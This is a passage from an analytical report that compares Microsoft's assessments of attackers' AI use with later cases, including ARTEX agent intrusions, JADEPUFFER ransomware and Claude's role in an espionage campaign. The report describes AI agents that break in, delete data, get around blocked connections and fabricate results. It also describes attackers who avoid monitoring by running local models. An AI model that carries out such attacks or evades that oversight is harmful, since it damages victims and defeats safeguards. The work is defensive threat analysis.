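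Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from research to a break-in or to decide what to take.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which fits what Microsoft later wrote about reliability.

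Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The company had not published technical traces, such as server addresses, that others could use to look for the same attackers. It also had to correct its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could.

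The complaint about missing traces is fair, and outsiders still can't check the 80% to 90% figure. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that several other companies have described similar attacks.

Neither case contradicts what Microsoft wrote in March, because Microsoft was describing what it had observed itself, and 17 or 30 targets may not count as large-scale. But "early experimentation" understated what attackers in general were doing, since agents had already helped them steal data from real organisations.

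### Malware that calls a model

Malware that contacts a model while it runs usually automates a much smaller part of an attack. LameHug, which became public in July 2025, sent its model fixed requests and ran the commands that came back, which collected information about the computer and copied documents. The attackers could have written those commands into the program. Leaving them out gives antivirus software less to recognise, but the malware stops working if it can't reach the model, and its traffic to the model may reveal it.

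Other examples were less advanced. In November 2025 Google described PromptFlux, malware that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise it. Google judged that it was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's computer or network. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

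Microsoft was therefore right to call these efforts experimental in March. It also listed delay as one of their limits, because the malware has to wait for the model's output.

### Ransomware without a key

Stronger evidence of an agent working by itself appeared on 1 July 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the cloud security company Sysdig considered the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator.

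The agent got into a server through a known flaw and searched it for passwords. It then attacked a second server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It later deleted whole databases. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate pieces of code that the agent sent.

The best evidence that an AI was running the attack is how it dealt with failure. It created an administrator account and then couldn't sign in. Within 31 seconds it had sent 15 lines of new code that removed the faulty account and created a working one. A person would probably have needed longer to read the error and find the cause. The code was also full of comments explaining why each step was worth taking, but as with Coral Sleet's malware, comments alone would be weaker evidence.

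Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions to the agent and didn't know where the password for the second server came from. A person may have chosen that server and supplied the password, so "end to end" describes only the part of the attack that Sysdig could observe.

The attack was destructive but badly planned. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and did not save it, so according to Clark the victim could not have recovered the files even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note appears throughout Bitcoin's documentation as an example. It also belongs to a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator controlled the wallet.

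Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, took these mistakes as a sign of an amateur. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, quotes his objection that news reports had started to treat the agent as the attacker and forgotten the person directing it. His objection is fair, but it doesn't conflict with Sysdig's main finding, because a person can start an attack without taking part in the technical steps.

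Microsoft calls the same attacker Storm-3168. In August, *JADEPUFFER* (The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, 2026) presented the ransomware case as one of the first of its kind. In September, *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) described an attack from early June, three months after Microsoft's March report, in which the attacker deleted a company's data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The attacker had taken over two accounts meant for software rather than people, and used one to explore the victim's systems and the other to do most of the damage.

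The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) reports that this attack destroyed most of the targeted storage accounts, but every attempt to delete a database failed because the request used a version of Azure's interface that didn't support the operation.

### ARTEX

Agents became much easier to get in July 2026, when a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides the work among several agents that choose and run the tools. ARTEX doesn't include a language model, so the user must connect one, most often a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

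The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) says attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others had already copied it, and a commercial version is also available.

By early November, according to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles, or control panels, that anyone could reach over the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes consoles behind firewalls. Many people had installed ARTEX, but the count doesn't measure how many had used it to attack anyone.

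The FBI also reported that financially motivated attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike, a security company that found some of the attackers' infrastructure, did not identify the attackers in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

The FBI's notice also covers an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a company that makes IT management software. The FBI says the attack "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", a tenant being one organisation's part of a cloud service. But Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes *attempted* sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants. The safer reading is that the attackers could try to enter that many organisations,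 not that they got into them all.

Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a Chinese group. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026), the group used ARTEX to automate its attacks and misused credentials belonging to ConnectWise's backup application. Microsoft's view had changed quickly. It published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) on 21 October, seven and a half months after writing that it had not seen agents used on a large scale.

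A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Crystal Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. US agencies blame Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. None of the six was among the five groups in Microsoft's 2024 report. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) also mentions news reports that attackers had used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies.

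### Two hundred targets in eleven days

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the broadest campaign, in which a Chinese state-backed group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Starting on 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, defence bodies and telecommunications companies. CrowdStrike considers this campaign separate from the ConnectWise attack.

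The number of victims depends on what counts as a break-in. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that the group compromised about 140 targets in 11 days. That figure comes from CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or showed enough evidence of a break-in for moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at only nine organisations. The group may have done more that CrowdStrike didn't see, or it may have collected access for later use.

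CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the attacks, so it could see more of the operator's role than Sysdig could. The agents did the technical work, but the operator told them to collect administrators' passwords and find out which computers had security software. In one intrusion, the operator also gave an agent the keys it needed to get in, which the victim had not changed since 2022, and the agent used them to read mailboxes.

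*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign as one person directing a hierarchy of agents that shared what they had learned and changed course when blocked. The campaign differed from Anthropic's espionage case mainly in the number of targets. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that the company had never seen a state-backed group use agents at this scale. His comment supports Microsoft's March statement as a description of the situation at that time.

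Attackers' use of agents was growing quickly by then. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks involving agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October. A framework that anyone could download is a likely reason for much of the increase, though some of it may have come from analysts getting better at recognising such attacks.

### Agents inside the network

In March, Microsoft wrote that AI helped attackers decide where to go next in a victim's network but did not automate the movement. By autumn, it was reporting cases in which agents acted inside victims' systems.

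Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets, the passwords that applications use to sign in. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish these with their code. Agents then used the secrets to enter the systems of the applications' owners and take further actions there.

The case Maniath and Jasmin described on 1 December is more detailed. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another framework intended for authorised testing, against an internet provider. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the agent examined the first server, found a way into its database and started reading customers' records. It spread to other servers at the same time. When the victim's network blocked a direct connection to the outside, the agent routed its traffic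 through a server it had already taken over.

This covers discovery, lateral movement and collection, three of the seven stages for which Microsoft had cited no case in March. A person may still have guided the operation, but the agent revised its failed attempts without waiting for human input.

### Can a beginner run such an attack?

The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. This is plausible in principle, because the user only has to describe a goal. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested also needed no expert instructions, although nobody was defending the systems they attacked.

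The campaigns the FBI singled out don't show that beginners have succeeded with ARTEX. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a state-backed group, and nobody has said how skilled the South Korean attackers were. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and its operator knew enough to direct the agents around security software. Microsoft wrote that the six groups it named used ARTEX to speed up their existing work.

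The JADEPUFFER attack is better evidence for the FBI's view, if Walton is right that its operator was an amateur. The agent was able to destroy a company's data, but the operator had apparently not made sure that anyone could restore it, which is what ransomware victims pay for. An unskilled person who leaves everything to an agent may therefore be able to do serious damage before they can earn much money from it.

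### How fast are these attacks?

Microsoft and the FBI described the speed of ARTEX in different ways. According to Greig, Microsoft wrote that ARTEX "can" get from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access in minutes, which describes the tool's capability. The FBI wrote that some actual intrusions had reached privileged access in under three hours. It cited the same source for this as for the ConnectWise attack, so the figure probably comes from that campaign.

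The table shows where each measurement starts and stops. A web shell is a hidden program that lets an attacker run commands on a server.

| Case | Reported time | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, according to Microsoft | "A matter of minutes" | Reconnaissance | Lasting, privileged access |
| ARTEX, according to the FBI | Under 3 hours in some intrusions | First targeting | Privileged access |
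| CyberStrikeAI at the internet provider | 7 minutes | First command that analysts recovered | Search of customers' records |
| CyberStrikeAI at the internet provider | 13 minutes | First command that analysts recovered | Web shells on three more servers |
| Storm-3168 in Azure | About 7 minutes | Start of the destruction | End of the destruction |

The measured length of an attack can change a great deal depending on the starting point. Storm-3168 spent almost 16 hours exploring the victim's systems through one of the accounts it had taken over before it deleted anything. The whole attack lasted about 18 hours, which would have given the company a reasonable chance of stopping it. An ordinary script could have made a hundred deletion requests in seven minutes, so we can learn little about AI from this part of the attack. The times for the internet provider leave out any preparation before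 the first command that Microsoft recovered.

CrowdStrike's Meyers told Kapko that a human attacker at a keyboard typically runs up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many, but an attack doesn't necessarily finish 37 times sooner, because agents try many things that don't work and can be very wasteful. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), or roughly a billion words, though much of that was probably material the agents reread at each step.

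None of these cases includes a record of how long the same attackers would have taken without AI. The closest available comparison is the claim in Microsoft's annual report that AI had cut some work after a break-in from days to minutes. *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) presented that report on 1 October, before most of the published ARTEX cases.

The speed can also make attacks easier to detect. Microsoft wrote that ARTEX does nothing by default to hide its activity, and that its bursts of requests are the most reliable way to detect it. The FBI warned that defenders may have little time to act once they are alerted. But security software can respond without waiting for a person, and the FBI listed several attempts by ARTEX agents to reach victims' central servers that such software had blocked.

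### How the March judgement held up

Microsoft's statement that it had not seen large-scale use of agents was out of date by October at the latest. The attacks happened before they were reported. Storm-3168 attacked Azure in June, and the FBI dates the abuse of ARTEX to August, so the situation had started to change within three to five months of the statement.

Microsoft's description of how people and AI divide the work has held up better, but only in part. Microsoft wrote in March that people kept control of objectives, targets and decisions about what to deploy. In the CrowdStrike case, a person still set the objectives. But at the internet provider, the agent appears to have worked out many of the steps on its own, including how to get around a blocked connection. Attackers now leave more decisions to agents once an attack is under way.

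The judgement that AI had brought no fundamentally new kinds of attack also still holds. Microsoft wrote in November that ARTEX uses existing tools and techniques, and Clark and Meyers both concluded the same about the attacks they had studied.

Microsoft was right that agents were unreliable, and they still made serious mistakes in the summer. It was less right to expect their unreliability to hold attackers back. Unreliability matters most to a group that has one important target and needs to stay unnoticed. A group with 200 targets can accept that its agents fail at most of them, because another attempt takes little effort. Vapor Panda's campaign suggests that even spies, who usually try to stay hidden, sometimes find unreliable agents worth using.

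## Did attackers come to rely more on AI, or did Microsoft see more?

Attackers came to rely more on AI, and Microsoft also saw more of their use of it. Attackers now use AI for more kinds of work than they did in early 2024, and some leave much of a break-in to it. But Microsoft's two reports can't show how much of the difference between them comes from growth in attackers' use of AI, because Microsoft studied different attackers, counted different things as AI use and found its evidence in different ways. There is still little evidence of how much most attackers depend on AI.

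### Five groups, then four

The number of groups Microsoft named in each report doesn't measure how many hackers were using AI, because Microsoft chose the groups as examples. In February 2024 it named five groups, from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, to illustrate a range of methods. In March 2026 it named four North Korean groups (Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Emerald Sleet) to illustrate trends among attackers in general, including criminals who demand ransoms.

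The number of groups a company finds also depends on how well it can detect them. Suppose 50 groups used AI in both years, and Microsoft could recognise one in ten of them in 2024 and half in 2026. It would have found five groups and then 25, even though the groups' behaviour had not changed.

Microsoft was collecting more data by 2026. It reported 65 trillion security signals a day in early 2024 and more than 165 trillion in its 2026 annual report. Most of these signals have nothing to do with attackers' use of AI, so Microsoft's view of that use may not have improved by the same factor. But its analysts also had a better idea of what to look for, such as emoji in malware.

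The evidence in 2024 came from OpenAI accounts belonging to known groups. In March 2026, Microsoft often wrote only that it had "observed" something, which could mean it had seen a chatbot account, a malware sample, a job application or a victim's network. It credited an AI company for only one example, which came from the 2024 report.

Some of what looks new in the 2026 report is also older. In June 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had seen North Korean IT workers using AI since 2024, but a reader comparing only the two main reports could easily think this started much later.

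Neither report gives the share of attacks that involved AI. Microsoft came closest in 2026, when it stated that most malicious use of AI centred on producing text, code or media. That could be true whether AI played a part in 5% of attacks or 95%.

### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a model can read what its users type. In February 2024 the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI could know what the first report described only by spying on chatbot sessions. He assumed that the terms of service allowed it and that other AI companies did the same.

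Schneier's remark about privacy needs some qualification. Microsoft started from servers it had already linked to the five groups, so the companies did not have to read everyone's conversations to find the groups. But OpenAI must have examined what the groups had asked, and it could presumably do the same for any other user.

Hacking groups that read the 2024 report learned that OpenAI might connect their servers to their accounts. Careful groups could then have used new servers, bought access through a reseller or switched to another model. Later monitoring may therefore have caught mostly less careful groups, in which case AI companies would underestimate how much careful groups use their models.

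Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. In early 2024 these models were much weaker than GPT-4, so a group that wanted privacy had to accept worse answers. They have since become good enough for real attacks. DeepSeek's models were popular among attackers using ARTEX, which the FBI attributed to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards. Some of these attackers may have used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could see their requests but American AI companies could not.

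Microsoft probably missed more of attackers' AI use in 2026 than in 2024 because of open-weight models. Correcting for this would make the growth look larger, whereas most of the other corrections make it look smaller.

### Emerald Sleet over time

Emerald Sleet is the only group that Microsoft linked to AI in both reports. In 2024 Microsoft gave it four technique labels, and no group had more. In March 2026 Microsoft only repeated its earlier finding that the group used AI to research vulnerabilities, so the two reports don't show how the group used AI in between.

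Other companies, which call the group Kimsuky, have filled some of this gap, though each company defines groups slightly differently. In May 2026 Securelist, the research blog of the security company Kaspersky, reported that the code of HelloDoor, one of Kimsuky's malicious programs, contained comments that looked AI-generated.

The South Korean security company Genians found much more. It spent months studying logs from servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers, and found that the group also used the servers to develop malware and experiment with AI. Someone had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which are programs for running language models on one's own computer.

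The logs also contain evidence that the group ran the programs after downloading them. Ollama creates a pair of key files the first time someone starts it, and the files were there. GPT4All had created the kind of database it makes when a user connects it to a collection of documents, which lets the model search them for relevant passages before it answers a question. A spy could use this feature to search thousands of stolen files without sending any of them to an AI company.

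Kimsuky had also collected software for building AI agents and for transcribing recorded speech, which would be useful for going through stolen calls or meetings. The collection also included Korean-language tutorials saved from blogs and online communities. Genians concluded that the group was still learning, and found no sign that it had trained its own model.

The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* presents local models as Kimsuky's way of avoiding AI companies' monitoring and safety filters. That is a likely motive, but the group does not seem to have given up on commercial models, since it had also collected software for connecting its own programs to OpenAI's models, including through Microsoft's cloud. Running models locally also did not hide the group's work from everyone, because Genians could study traces left on servers.

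Genians also reported that Kimsuky had been using AI-generated documents as bait since 2026. Part of its evidence is two English documents with creation times of 5:00:04 a.m. on 11 March and 5:00:44 a.m. on 24 March. A person is unlikely to finish two documents at almost exactly the same time of day, so a scheduled program probably created them, but such a program could fill in a template without AI. The polished layout and the emoji in the headings of another document are somewhat better evidence of AI.

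In October 2026 Microsoft described Kimsuky's use of AI as "expanding", the lowest rank it gave any North Korean group. This fits Genians' view that Kimsuky was still learning. The low rank may also reflect what Microsoft could see, because a group that runs models on its own servers leaves less evidence with AI companies.

Emerald Sleet therefore seems to use AI for more things than it did in 2024, but shows little sign of depending on it. According to Genians, its recent attacks continue a campaign that researchers described in 2023 and use the same kind of scripts. The group was also writing to policy experts long before it had chatbots. If it lost access to AI, it would probably go back to writing its own emails and bait documents, and produce fewer of them.

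### Microsoft's adoption scale

Microsoft published the ranking on 29 October 2026. It was the company's most systematic attempt to describe how far particular groups had adopted AI, but it covered only North Korean groups. According to IntelFusions, the scale has four stages. Groups at the "emerging" stage are experimenting with AI, and those at the "operationalized" stage have built it into their whole workflow. The "expanding" and "accelerating" stages are in between.

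| Stage | Groups | Examples of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Three fake companies in a week; a system for planting malware in private code repositories; fake job applicants |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Fake telecoms companies; more than 100 phishing files; use of ARTEX; more advanced malware |
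| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possible AI-generated voice and video |
| Emerging | None | |

The ranks seem to measure how much of a group's work involves AI rather than how much the AI does by itself. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet had started using ARTEX, whose agents can carry out most of a break-in, yet both ranked below Jasper Sleet, whose workers mainly use AI to get and keep jobs.

The ranks don't measure reliance either, because a group could use AI at every step and still be able to manage without it. Jasper Sleet, which has the top rank, may also rely heavily on AI, if Anthropic is right that many of the group's workers can't program without a model.

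The scale also cannot show growth, because Microsoft did not publish ranks for earlier years. Based on the 2024 profiles, Forest Blizzard would probably have ranked as "emerging", since Microsoft described it as exploring a new technology. Emerald Sleet might already have ranked as "expanding", since it was using models to support an active phishing operation. In that case, its rank would have stayed the same for more than two and a half years, while the group apparently went from asking a chatbot for help to running its own models.

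Microsoft was also more certain about some groups than others. It thought it "highly likely" that Coral Sleet had used an AI development platform to build its system for planting malware. It thought Sapphire Sleet had only "likely" used AI in an August attack on Rust software, and it based this mainly on the malware being much better than the group's earlier tools. A group that hides its use of AI well could be ranked too low. No group was in the "emerging" stage, perhaps because all eight had moved past experimenting, but groups that are only experimenting are also the hardest to notice.

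### Products and striking cases

Microsoft's commercial interests differed somewhat between the two years. In 2026 its advice on AI threats included a new Security Dashboard for AI, still in public preview, and Agent 365, a product for managing companies' AI agents. Such products are easier to sell when the threat seems more serious. In 2024 Microsoft was also selling security products, but it had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was selling access to OpenAI's models. Both companies would have preferred those models to seem of little use to hackers.

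If these interests affected what Microsoft wrote, they could have made the threat sound smaller in 2024 and larger in 2026, which would exaggerate the growth. There is no evidence that they changed any particular finding. Microsoft also said in 2026 that it had not seen agents used on a large scale and that people still chose the targets, neither of which helps to sell AI security products. Some of its advice, such as requiring multi-factor authentication on every account, has little to do with AI.

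Commercial interest probably has more effect on which findings a company publishes and how dramatically it describes them. Genians has a commercial interest too, since it recommends that organisations strengthen the kind of detection software it sells, but its description of Kimsuky's servers is more detailed than almost anything in Microsoft's March report.

What counts as news also changed. In early 2024, it was newsworthy that a Russian military unit had asked a chatbot about regular expressions. Two years later, few people would have read a report about that, so companies had less reason to describe routine use and more reason to look for impressive cases. Published cases could therefore become more striking every year even if the typical hacker kept asking for the same help with scripts and emails.

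### What OpenAI and Google reported

OpenAI's figures don't show rapid growth in the number of cases. In October 2024 it reported disrupting more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of that year. A year later, it reported a total of more than 40 since February 2024. Many of these were propaganda campaigns or scams, so the totals don't measure hacking alone. They also depend on how many cases OpenAI investigated and published.

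OpenAI also reached much the same conclusion each time. In 2024 it had seen no evidence that its models had led to meaningful breakthroughs in attackers' ability to create new malware. In 2025 it wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Microsoft likewise thought AI had mainly made existing work quicker.

Google's reports suggest that more groups were already using AI when Microsoft published its 2024 report than the five it profiled. In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, and that Iranian and Chinese groups used it most. Less than a year earlier, Microsoft had described groups from four countries. Some of the other hackers may have started in between, but many were probably already using AI, either on platforms that Microsoft and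 OpenAI couldn't see or on OpenAI's without anyone noticing.

Google's assessment changed more than OpenAI's. In January 2025, Google reported that AI made hackers more productive but gave them no new capabilities. In November 2025, it described malware that contacts a model while running as the start of a new phase. Microsoft described such malware more cautiously four months later. But in February 2026, Google said it still had not seen state-backed groups make a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat, a position close to Microsoft's.

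Google has since reported a different kind of AI abuse. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that a suspected North Korean group, which Google calls Midnight Neptune, exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware in attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Because Google and Microsoft use different names and group attackers differently, adding Google's cases to Microsoft's could count some groups twice.

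### What Britain's cyber agency reported

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a useful check on Microsoft because it is a government agency that does not sell security software. In January 2024 it judged that attackers of every type were already using AI to some degree. It also thought AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. So even before Microsoft's first report, AI use was probably wider than its five profiles could show.

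In May 2025 the agency expected AI to keep making parts of an attack more effective. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. The attacks of 2026 came closer to full automation than that forecast might have suggested, though people still chose the goals.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC still judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but it considers AI highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. At the start of November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a coming rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited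 flaws.

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used AI agent frameworks, mainly ARTEX. Attackers combined these with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because the agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, and did not need newly discovered flaws.

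The agency wrote that the tools gave attackers no new capability, but also that they produced "an uplift in capability". It seems to have meant that the individual techniques were already available, but agents let an attacker use them faster, more cheaply and on more targets. Microsoft made nearly the same judgement about ARTEX.

The two differ more on who uses AI. Microsoft named only North Korean groups in March and in its October ranking. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports the agency's warning that criminals and states, including China and Russia, increasingly use AI. Microsoft also named Chinese groups once it started reporting on ARTEX, which is further evidence that the March focus on North Korea came from the examples Microsoft chose.

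However, the agency's view is not entirely independent of the companies'. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* says the agency's assessments combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Microsoft's findings may well be among these, so when NCSC and Microsoft agree, they may partly be relying on the same evidence. Defenders getting better at recognising ARTEX could also explain part of the reported rise since September.

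### How much of the growth was real?

The growth in attacks by AI agents is almost certainly real. Better monitoring could explain why Microsoft found more groups asking for help with scripts, but it can't explain why agents were carrying out large parts of break-ins in 2026. The models the five groups used in 2023 were not good enough to do this, and ARTEX did not exist until July 2026. Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Sysdig, the FBI and Microsoft have all described attacks by agents, and several had their own evidence. Most of this growth came after Microsoft's March report.

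AI use in earlier stages, such as phishing, fake identities and malware development, probably grew too, but by less than the two reports suggest. Google's findings and the British agency's 2024 assessment both indicate that many more attackers were already using AI than Microsoft described at the time. There is better evidence that some groups began using AI for more advanced work. Coral Sleet's AI-assisted malware, for example, is much more sophisticated than the basic scripts that the five groups wanted in 2024.

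Attackers' reliance on AI is harder to judge, and it varies a great deal. According to Anthropic, the British ransomware seller and some of the North Korean IT workers appear to have depended on AI almost completely. Vapor Panda's campaign also relied on AI, since its operator could hardly have attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days without AI agents, but the group had been spying for years before it had them. There is no good evidence that reliance grew much for Emerald Sleet, the one group that can be followed from 2024.

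AI companies could find out more by tracking how a group's attacks change after they ban the group, although they would need data from companies that can see the attacks. This would not work for a group like Kimsuky that runs models on its own servers, because nobody else can cut off its access to them.
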